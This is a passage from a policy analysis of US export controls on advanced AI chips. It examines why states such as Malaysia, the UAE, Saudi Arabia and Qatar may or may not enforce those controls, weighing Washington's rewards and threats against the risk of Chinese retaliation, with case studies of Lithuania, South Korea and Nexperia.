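On paper, Malaysia has already promised much of what Washington wants. In October 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, in which Malaysia agreed to align with unilateral US export controls and to ensure that its companies neither undermine those controls nor "backfill" by selling what American firms are barred from selling. In return, Washington kept its general tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 per cent, below the 25 per cent it had threatened in July, and exempted a long list of products.

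The tariff threat that had helped produce this promise soon weakened. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind these tariffs did not authorise them. The president can still restrict imports under other laws, but most of them require an investigation first. The ruling took away much of what Malaysia had received for signing and left the agreement's standing in doubt. The agreement was also to take effect only once both governments had completed their domestic procedures.

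Malaysia has not acted as if the clause binds it. It still says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and its trade minister has only advised data-centre operators to comply with the November rule. But the clause is awkward for Malaysia, because an American official who accuses it of tolerating evasion can point to a promise its prime minister signed.

### A rule that its author may trade away

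Washington has meanwhile been relaxing its own restrictions on China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to buyers in China. To qualify, the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that total shipments to China stay at or below half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

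The same rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in third countries. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

Nvidia must also give the US government 25 per cent of its revenue from the sales, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). By mid-May, none of the ten approved Chinese buyers had received an H200. But Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* cites congressional committee data showing that the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is about three times the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025, though the two counts use different units. A Malaysian customs officer could still reasonably question the purpose of seizing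 30 servers in October.

Washington has also suspended an expansion of its export blacklist, the Entity List. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list to companies that listed firms own, so that a listed firm could not buy through a subsidiary. It suspended this affiliates rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce between the United States and China expires.

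The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that the Commerce Department also added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. It had held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid tension with Beijing. The first new listings were seven companies in South-East Asia. Although one is a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, governments in the region could still conclude that Washington finds it easier to punish the middlemen than the customers.

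The Megaspeed listing caused an argument over its scope. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that BIS had left out the usual footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. BIS rejected that reading and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made.

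#### The Shenzhen meeting

The same divided administration issued the November rule. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for action for months while Trump's courtship of Xi Jinping delayed it. Bessent secured the rule hours before he and Trump left for Asia.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, but the meeting did not change it. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the talks, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In an interview that week, Trump suggested letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers in two or three years, once newer models have overtaken them. Beijing is relying on Trump to hold back the officials who want more restrictions. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told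 The Straits Times that Xi's team needs to "negotiate night and day" with its friends in the administration before the two leaders meet again at the G20 summit in December.

#### Why a small state hesitates

A state that enforces the rule loses revenue immediately and may not recover it if Washington reverses its policy. Once Malaysian data centres have turned away their Chinese customers, those customers will sign contracts elsewhere, and the government will struggle to bring them back.

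Enforcing costs the invented host 1.2 per cent of GDP and earns it a reward of 0.1 per cent, so it needs an expected punishment of more than 1.1 per cent to enforce. The punishment itself is 1.5 per cent. If the host thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington will trade the rule away before it punishes anyone, the expected punishment is only 1.5 × 0.7, or 1.05 per cent, even if punishment is otherwise certain. The host would not enforce, and hiring more BIS inspectors would not change that. It will enforce only if it puts the chance of the rule being traded away below about 27 per cent.

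The timing gives hosts another reason to wait. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Companies can send BIS comments on the rule, which is formally interim, until 19 January, according to The National Law Review (2026). The deadline for data centres with large Chinese customers is 17 February. A government loses little by doing nothing until January, because BIS is unlikely to punish a country for evasion before the deadline, and by then the government will know whether the rule survived the negotiations.

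There are good reasons to think the rule will survive. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, under presidents of both parties. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that Washington had taken national security export controls "off the table" in its trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Members of both parties in Congress want to attach export-control bills to this year's defence legislation, and the Democrats won both chambers in November. A law would be much harder to trade away at a summit than a rule that BIS can suspend with a two-page notice.

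Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that Washington is also sending export-control officers to its embassies, and that American officials will begin vetting owners of Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the next three months. Companies that keep serving large Chinese customers without a licence face fines, criminal charges or blacklisting.

On balance, the threats against individual companies are the most credible, because BIS can carry them out alone and has just done so. Threats to punish a whole country through its exports are much less credible, although export losses are the ones that would move a finance minister. The chance that Washington drops the whole rule is probably below 27 per cent. It is more likely to keep the rule but grant enough exceptions to make enforcement look foolish, and a small state has to worry about both.

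### Who pays for the punishment

Country-wide penalties also hit people who have done nothing wrong. Singapore's telecoms companies and research institutes need the same licences as its resellers, and Matthias Hendrichs, the adviser to AI companies, told CNA that he expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. Outside the five countries, chip designers based in Israel cannot get the "authorised" status that lets foreign factories make their advanced chips without extra hurdles, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight.

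A penalty may still be justified, because some harm to lawful users gives a government a reason to act. A penalty that fell only on smugglers would give voters and exporters nothing to complain about. But lawful users have reason to press their government for enforcement only if they know it would end the penalty, and nobody has told them that it would.

Mint suggests that chips which Chinese customers have to give up could go to American companies, which are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries and are struggling to build enough data centres at home. A Malaysian operator waiting for a licence while an American rival fills the data hall next door will probably think this is intended, even though it may be a side effect. This makes it harder for a minister to defend enforcement as a contribution to anyone's security.

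#### Chinese chips as an alternative

Punished buyers may turn to Chinese chips. In China, the share of the AI server market held by Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers is set to fall from 34 per cent last year to 21 per cent in 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in The Korea Times. This is limited evidence about other countries, because Beijing has its own reasons to keep American chips out, and Chinese suppliers who are winning most of their home market may have little left to export.

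In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day or two. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had warned earlier that month that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules. The episode suggests that, for now, a host dependent on Nvidia could lose more by provoking Washington than it could gain from Huawei. A long interruption in supply from Nvidia would change that.

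Closing the rental route could also push chips into China. Mint cites research by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimates that Chinese companies get 24 per cent of their computing power by remote access. If they lose that access, smuggled chips become more valuable to them, and a Malaysian operator with idle servers would have a buyer. Mint raises the possibility of a rush to smuggle, in which case the countries that obeyed the rental rule would immediately need more customs officers.

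#### How BIS chose the five

BIS has called the risk of diversion in the five countries unacceptable but has not published how it measured that risk. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, finds the choice of the four South-East Asian countries unsurprising. According to the White House, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Fedasiuk calls Brazil the outlier and guesses that it was included because it has a lot of computing power and weak rules on disclosing who owns companies.

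Other omissions are hard to explain from public evidence. C4ADS found restricted chips passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but only Malaysia is among the five. License applications for the UAE, once the most likely target of the 2007 proposal because of its trade with Iran, now carry a presumption of approval. Classified reports may justify these decisions, but a government that cannot see them will still suspect that good relations with Washington matter more than customs enforcement, and will work on those relations.

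BIS has also changed how it reads its 2023 rule. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the new reading makes violations of some past rentals to Chinese companies that BIS appeared to allow at the time. BIS has advised companies that broke the rule to report themselves. If officials applied the same hindsight to countries, they could find that Malaysia had "tolerated evasion" in 2024 by permitting a trade that its own lawyers, and most American ones, considered legal.

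Some vagueness may be deliberate, since publishing a minimum encourages governments to do no more than that. Some tax havens, for example, met the 2009 target of 12 treaties by signing them with one another. But that target at least got every haven to sign treaties, and FATF's lists led countries to change their laws even though its standards were published. A government that knows neither what would put it on BIS's list nor what would take it off has more reason to spend money on lobbyists than on inspectors.

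## Access to chips as a reward for enforcement

The United States can also reward states that cooperate. Because it decides who may buy advanced chips, it can let one country's companies buy them freely while companies elsewhere wait for a licence. Usually, a state or its leading AI company drops Chinese suppliers, accepts American security rules for its data centres and promises to invest in the United States. In return, it gets approval for a large purchase or no longer has to apply.

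Access to chips is part of the reward, R, in the inequality. The invented host's reward was only 0.1 per cent of GDP, and it would have to exceed 0.75 per cent for the host to enforce without any new threat. Chips could plausibly be worth that much to a country that is counting on data centres for its growth, since a data hall without chips earns very little.

### How the UAE earned its access

The United Arab Emirates has the broadest access to American chips in the Gulf. Its main AI company is G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. G42 used to have close ties to Chinese firms, and American officials feared that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China.

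G42 gave up many of its Chinese ties before it got a large supply of chips. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, G42 promised to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and take a seat on its board. G42 also told American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment. The UAE reportedly removed Chinese staff and replaced Chinese-built systems, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025).

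In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. The main project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned 5 gigawatts of data centres, more than three times Malaysia's present capacity. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that each side was to match the other's investment dollar for dollar, that only approved American operators could run the data centres, and that G42 would get 20 per cent of the AI processors bound for the UAE.

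The chips came slowly, and the first licences went to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, the chips would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, or 2 per cent of the planned campus.

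### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS took the UAE off its lists of countries that raise concerns about missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and moved it into Country Group A:5, whose members are mostly NATO countries and other close allies. The UAE is the only member that does not belong to the multilateral export-control regimes, in which supplier states agree on common lists of sensitive goods, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

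On its own, the move would have freed AI chips for the whole country, because BIS was not enforcing its chip licence requirement against A:5 members. The rule's text, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the requirement for the UAE and exempts only listed recipients:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned corporations
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
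- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so a trading company in Dubai still needs a licence. Listed companies must also obey the rules on forbidden uses and customers. The November limit on renting to Chinese companies presumably applies to G42 as it does to everyone else.

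Other Emirati companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS looks at the applicant's compliance record. According to National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*, this process is "undefined" and some private companies will probably gain little from the rule in the near term.

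The rule cites much more than export controls in the UAE's favor. It begins with military cooperation against Iran and its allies, including a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the war that began in February 2026. It then mentions trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States before describing the UAE's export-control system, which dates back to the 2007 law, and the BIS officer stationed there to watch for diversion. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, chip access also depends on the UAE's renewed promise to match its AI investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

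BIS estimates that the rule will save about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork. The main benefit is certainty, because a single refusal could leave G42 with a data hall without chips.

### The deadline for G42

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" by then or win renewed approval through the process open to other Emirati firms.

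Nobody outside the government seems to know what becoming a US company means. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, suggests that it could mean just incorporating in an American state, or could require selling a majority stake to an American firm. A middle course would put the most sensitive parts of G42 under a separate, American-controlled board. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

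An expiry date gives Washington leverage that a permanent exemption would not. The United States cannot easily take back chips that are already running in Abu Dhabi, so its leverage comes from the chips that G42 still wants. To withhold those chips under a permanent exemption, officials would have to revoke it, openly punishing a military partner. With an expiry date, they can let the exemption lapse, and the UAE has to persuade them to renew it.

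The prospect of more chips encourages good conduct only if conduct affects whether access is renewed. Suppose future chips would bring G42 $2 billion in profit, and secretly serving a forbidden customer would bring $300 million. G42 has a financial reason to obey only if breaking the rule would lower its chance of renewal by more than 15 percentage points, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.

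The demand that G42 become a US company doesn't reward compliance, because it concerns ownership. G42 could keep every promise and still lose the exemption, or comply poorly and keep it by selling enough shares. Renewal through BIS would work better, since BIS says it considers an applicant's record.

The loss may also be smaller than the deadline makes it seem. Given the presumption of approval for the UAE, G42 would probably still get chips without its exemption, but with more paperwork and delay. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to keep the status without restructuring the companies. The UAE also has influence, since Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own parts of G42, and Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

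### What the host gives up

Under the 2025 terms, American companies would control four-fifths of the AI processors sent to the UAE. If the same split held across the whole 5-gigawatt campus, G42 would have about 1 gigawatt. The UAE would supply the land and electricity, but American firms would decide who could use most of the machines.

Becoming American would also make it harder for G42 to sell "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa. G42 promises these governments that they can use its computers without giving up legal control of their data, but American law enforcement with a warrant can demand data from a US company wherever the company keeps it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch" of these data centres.

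Giving up control makes enforcement cheaper for the host. Microsoft and Oracle answer directly to BIS and have far more to lose from a violation than a shell company does, so the host needs fewer inspectors. C falls in the inequality, but the host also loses part of what it hoped to gain from having chips.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia got the same approval as the UAE on the same day in November 2025. Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and during the crown prince's visit to Washington that week the kingdom raised its planned American investment from $600 billion to $1 trillion. Saudi access is still weaker because BIS can revoke the kingdom's licence, while the UAE's status is written into the regulations. Park attributes the difference partly to closer defence ties and partly to the BIS officer in the UAE, who makes compliance there "more legible to Washington".

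Humain expects to use 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, and the approved 35,000 are less than a tenth of that. In October 2026 Humain announced plans for about 27,000 more, a large share of which would serve an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Most of that plan still depends on final agreements.

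Qatar, a much smaller country, did better than either. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that Washington approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar on 23 November 2026. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest to QAI, the state's AI company. Washington also blacklisted Megaspeed that day.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
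|---|---|---|---|
| Chips approved | Up to 35,000 for G42 in 2025; no stated limit for exempt companies since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 for Humain in 2025 | 300,000 in November 2026 |
| Who gets them | Mostly American operators; 20% for G42 under the 2025 terms | Humain, which also plans capacity for an American customer | Up to two-thirds in American-owned data centres |
| Security of access | Exemption, which for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 | Licence that BIS can revoke | Export approval |
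| Known concessions | G42's break with Huawei; matching investment in the US | Humain's promise not to buy from Huawei; $1 trillion investment pledge | Partnerships on AI investment and critical minerals |

Qatar's commerce ministry described its AI partnership in terms of access to technology and reciprocal investment, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*. That description includes no requirement for Qatar to inspect warehouses or prosecute smugglers.

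### The Pax Silica declaration

The Pax Silica Declaration is the most general statement of the exchange. It launched an American-led initiative in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. The founding signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined in June 2026, and by August there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

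The Pax Silica text, in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, contains weak versions of both halves of the exchange. Signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology, and they "understand the importance of coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies" on sensitive technology. The word "respective" lets Singapore sign without giving up its policy of enforcing only its own laws.

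The declaration is not binding. The EU insisted that joining would not affect its own export controls, and it sought separate confirmation from the US that it could buy advanced chips without restrictions, as Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join* reports. Marco Perugini nonetheless argues in Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) that shared training programmes and a proposed $250 million fund will make it harder for members to leave, and that outsiders may come to look like less reliable partners when chips are scarce.

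On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants also signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), it calls the protection of sensitive technology "a shared endeavor" and proposes working groups, including one on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs". That group could eventually define what a hub has to do to earn easier access to chips.

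Singapore and Qatar both signed. The next day, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the rule that requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore. Qatar got its 300,000 chips a week later. Signing evidently does not guarantee access to chips.

### Enforcement or alignment

A reward encourages enforcement only if the state would lose it by not enforcing. Suppose the invented host gets chip access worth 1 per cent of GDP. If the access depends entirely on enforcement, the host gains 1.45 per cent of GDP by enforcing, which exceeds its cost of 1.2 per cent, so it enforces. But if four-fifths of the access would come anyway because the host invests in America and lets the US use its bases, only 0.2 per cent of GDP depends on enforcement. The gain then falls to 0.65 per cent, and the host doesn't enforce but still gets most of the access.

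The Gulf deals look closer to the second case. BIS credited the UAE with help in a war and a trillion dollars of investment before it mentioned controls. Singapore carried out inspections and prosecutions, but its companies still became subject to the new licence requirement. This may be because far more suspicious trade passes through Singapore than through the UAE, and a government that judges by results would treat Singapore more harshly. Even so, a Malaysian minister comparing the cases could reasonably conclude that a large investment fund does more to secure access to chips than a good customs service.

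Some also suspect that private money helped. Aryam Investment 1, an Emirati company, bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal. Just Security points out that Sheikh Tahnoon had bought the stake before the November 2025 approvals. The timing does not prove that the purchase led to the approvals. Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate if they won Congress. They have now won it, so G42's deadline will fall in the first months of a less friendly Congress.

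G42 promised to cut its Chinese ties after American officials objected to them, and it then got chips. This is good evidence that companies will change their suppliers to get chips, but much weaker evidence about whether the state will enforce the rules more strictly, for example by having officials in Dubai's free-trade zones open more crates. The July rule partly avoids that question by limiting licence-free chips to a short list of recipients, which makes missing chips easier to trace.

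### The dispute over spreading compute

Critics think these deals put powerful computers in places the United States cannot protect or fully trust. Some Trump administration officials worried that Gulf states' continuing ties to Beijing could let China's military benefit from the chips or from AI systems trained on them. Emirati state funds still invest in China, and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023. American operators and reporting rules reduce the risk of diversion but do not protect against missiles, and data centres in the UAE have already come under attack. Each delivery also makes the host more important to American AI companies, which makes it harder for Washington to refuse the next one.

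Supporters focus on total compute. In the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), Mohammed Soliman describes a "compute marathon" in which the country with the most computing capacity leads, and argues that the United States should build with partners abroad to outscale China. The Gulf has the land and cheap energy for this.

Supporters also argue that a host denied American chips will buy Chinese ones, and Washington will then have no say over how it uses them. This argument is not yet very convincing for training large models. EnterpriseAM notes that no rival matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. The argument is stronger for cloud services and for running finished models, which need less powerful chips and which Huawei already sells in the region.

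G42's history counts against the simplest argument for offering access, which is that restricting chip sales drives buyers towards China. G42 promised to leave Huawei while Washington was still blocking large chip sales to the Gulf, probably because it expected to get American chips if it did so. A permanent refusal would have removed that incentive, so there is still a case for offering access, but only after the host changes course.

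Other hosts cannot easily copy G42, because they do not know exactly what it agreed to. Soliman's memo urges the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements behind the Gulf approvals. Critics could then judge whether the requirements are strict enough, and a government in South-East Asia could work out what it would have to agree to for the same access.

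## Retaliation against states that do enforce

The targeted state may punish a government for enforcing, so a reward from Washington has to make up for that as well as for lost business. For chip controls, the targeted state is China. Its customs officers can turn away a country's goods, its commerce ministry can withhold minerals or parts, its officials can pressure foreign companies that buy from the country, and its courts can penalise companies for obeying another state's sanctions. A state can also retaliate with force, as Iran did in the Gulf in 2026.

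China has used all of its economic methods against smaller states in the past decade. None of these disputes began with a seizure of AI chips, so they are better evidence of how much retaliation can cost than of how likely it is.

### Why the same ban costs a small economy more

Suppose China stops some trade with another country and each side loses a billion dollars. That is about 0.005 per cent of China's GDP, 0.08 per cent of the Netherlands' and 0.24 per cent of Malaysia's. Relative to GDP, the loss is about 44 times as large for Malaysia as for China.

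The damage also depends on how much trade there is to stop. The figures below are approximate and cover goods trade in 2024, except for Lithuania's, which are from 2021, before its dispute with China.

| | Share of exports going to China | Exports to China as % of GDP | China's GDP as a multiple of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan (including exports to Hong Kong) | 32% | 19% | 24 |
| South Korea | 20% | 7% | 10 |
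| Japan | 18% | 3% | 5 |
| Malaysia | 12% | 10% | 44 |
| Netherlands | 3% | 2% | 15 |
| Lithuania | 0.7% | 0.4% | 265 |

Malaysia sends China a smaller share of its exports than South Korea does, but more of its GDP is at risk because it exports so much relative to the size of its economy. The middle column is an upper bound on the loss, since exporters find other buyers for some of their goods and part of the price of each item pays for imported components. China also has to do without whatever it stops buying, which protects Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers more than it protects fruit growers.

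### Lithuania

In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwan" instead of the usual "Taipei". Lithuanian shipments to China were 91.4 per cent lower that December than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data cited in Bermingham's *Lithuanian exports nearly obliterated*. The European Commission's *WT/DS610* reports an 80 per cent fall for January to October 2022. China at first announced no ban, but its customs rejected the goods. In February 2022 it formally banned Lithuanian alcohol, beef, dairy products, logs and peat, citing health rules.

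Lithuania's direct trade with China was too small for its loss to do the economy much harm. Goods exports came to about 60 per cent of Lithuania's GDP and 0.7 per cent of them went to China, so losing 80 per cent of that trade would cost at most 0.34 per cent of GDP. In January 2022 the Bank of Lithuania forecast that losing direct trade alone would take 0.1 percentage points off growth that year and 0.3 points the next. Individual industries had much more to lose. Lithuanian laser makers sold about 30 per cent of their output to China, according to *China sanctions vs Taiwan investments* (Deveikis, 2022).

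China then blocked goods from other EU countries that contained Lithuanian parts, and pressed multinational companies to stop buying from Lithuania. A German car-parts maker with a large Chinese business, for example, had a reason to find another supplier. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Lithuania's confrontation with China over Taiwan* (2022) reports that the Bank of Lithuania's worst-case forecasts of the damage rose to 0.5 points for 2022 and 1.3 points for 2023 when it included the effect on investment. Most of the feared damage therefore came from how foreign companies might respond.

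Lithuania's economy held up fairly well. An OECD paper, *Lithuania's trade dependencies*, studied the episode using trade data on more than 5,000 products and attributed the limited loss to the country's low dependence on China and its wide range of customers. Malaysia could be hit harder, because its exports to China are about 25 times as large as Lithuania's relative to the size of each economy.

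The EU took China to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in January 2022. The Commission's lawyers struggled to prove that China had imposed restrictions at all, because much of the pressure was never put in writing, according to LRT's *EU once again asks to suspend WTO case over China's trade* (2025). The EU had the case suspended in January 2024 and again a year later. It ended the case in December 2025, telling WTO members that its key objectives "have been met" and trade had resumed, as Kanth (2025) reports in *WTO*. Lithuania did not object, but its foreign ministry pointed out that China still had restrictions on five categories of Lithuanian exports and sanctions on two Lithuanian banks, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*. The case ended without a ruling on whether China had broken WTO rules.

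### South Korea

South Korea's case came closer to the choice that chip controls pose, because an ally asked for the measure that China objected to. In July 2016 Seoul agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system whose radar China said could see into Chinese territory. From March 2017 Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. After the conglomerate Lotte gave up a golf course for the missile site, Chinese officials closed most of its 99 supermarkets in China, citing fire safety, and Lotte sold the business the following year. Hyundai's car sales in China fell by about 31 per cent, though Chinese rivals were also gaining on it.

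The Hyundai Research Institute, a private think tank in Seoul, estimated in 2017 that the dispute would cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won (about $7.5 billion), or 0.5 per cent of GDP. It put China's own loss at 0.01 per cent of GDP.

South Korea's total exports to China grew by about 14 per cent in 2017, even as China retaliated against South Korean companies over the deployment of an American THAAD missile-defence battery. Exports grew mainly because Chinese factories were buying more memory chips. China had punished the companies it could do without and kept buying from the others. The two governments repaired relations in October 2017, after Seoul said it had no plans to add to the existing THAAD battery, which stayed in place, join an American missile-defence network or form a military alliance with Japan and the United States.

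Both cases suggest a loss of around half a per cent of GDP, much less than the 2 per cent in the hypothetical supplier state's retaliation term. With T at 0.5, that state would enforce once it thought the chance of American punishment was above 0.45, whereas with T at 2 it would abstain whatever Washington threatened. But both cases mostly involved lost customers, and losing a supplier can be worse.

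### Nexperia and the missing car chips

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the US Entity List since December 2024. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions, saying this would stop Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, from moving operations to China. A Dutch court suspended Zhang a week later.

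The Netherlands was not enforcing an export control, and it denied acting for Washington. But documents the court released showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid a coming extension of the Entity List. Beijing therefore had grounds to connect the Dutch action to the American controls.

China responded within days by banning exports of Nexperia chips. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends most of them to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging, so the ban cut off customers worldwide. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. The chips cost pennies each, but a car cannot leave the factory without them, and carmakers need months to approve a replacement.

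The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025 and China relaxed its ban, but the court's decision still kept Wingtech from controlling Nexperia. Nexperia has since split, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. Its Chinese subsidiaries stopped taking instructions from headquarters and have been finding Chinese suppliers for their wafers.

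Wingtech has since sued Nexperia and several of its executives for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in a Chinese court, which has frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages* reports that Wingtech also wants $8 billion from the Dutch state, which legal experts think it is unlikely to get. Nexperia sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for $2 billion in November 2026. Managers appointed by the Dutch court have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese business and take a minority stake in the rest, which Wingtech calls expropriation.

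Wingtech's sales in the first half of 2026 were more than 90 per cent lower than a year earlier, and its shares carry a warning that the exchange may delist them. China accepted heavy losses at one of its own companies, so a government cannot assume that Beijing will limit its retaliation to protect Chinese businesses.

### Rare earths and other minerals

China can cut off supplies to a whole country, as it did to Nexperia's customers, because it refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. These metals go into strong magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines.

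China first restricted mineral exports in the chip dispute in July 2023, when it announced licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. The Dutch government had published its new limits on lithography machines three days earlier. The licence requirement covered every destination, so no one could prove that it was aimed at the Netherlands.

In April 2025, after President Trump announced his global tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. That October it announced much broader controls, which added five more rare earths and, for the first time, covered goods made abroad with Chinese material, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with American technology. A factory outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value.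 Officials would have reviewed applications involving the most advanced chips case by case.

China suspended its October rare earth controls after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). The April licensing rules still apply, including to dysprosium and terbium, which high-performance magnets need (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

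China also banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States in December 2024. It has suspended that ban until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), though exporters still need licences.

Export licensing is a more flexible threat than a ban because an official can approve magnet exports to one country in two weeks and leave another country's application unprocessed, without announcing anything. The delay would hurt manufacturers in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands long before their governments could show that it was deliberate.

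### Penalties for obeying foreign rules

Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids any organisation or person to implement, or help to implement, discriminatory measures that a foreign state has taken against Chinese citizens or companies. A company that complies with such measures can be sued in a Chinese court by those who lose money as a result.

Wingtech's lawsuit uses very similar words, accusing the defendants of having "implemented or assisted in implementing" the Dutch measures, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The case has not gone to trial, but the asset freeze already shows what a company with property in China risks by following its own government's orders.

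Beijing has applied the same idea to chips. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend processors, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who carried out the American measure might be breaking the 2021 law. China issued further decrees in 2026 to penalise firms that comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

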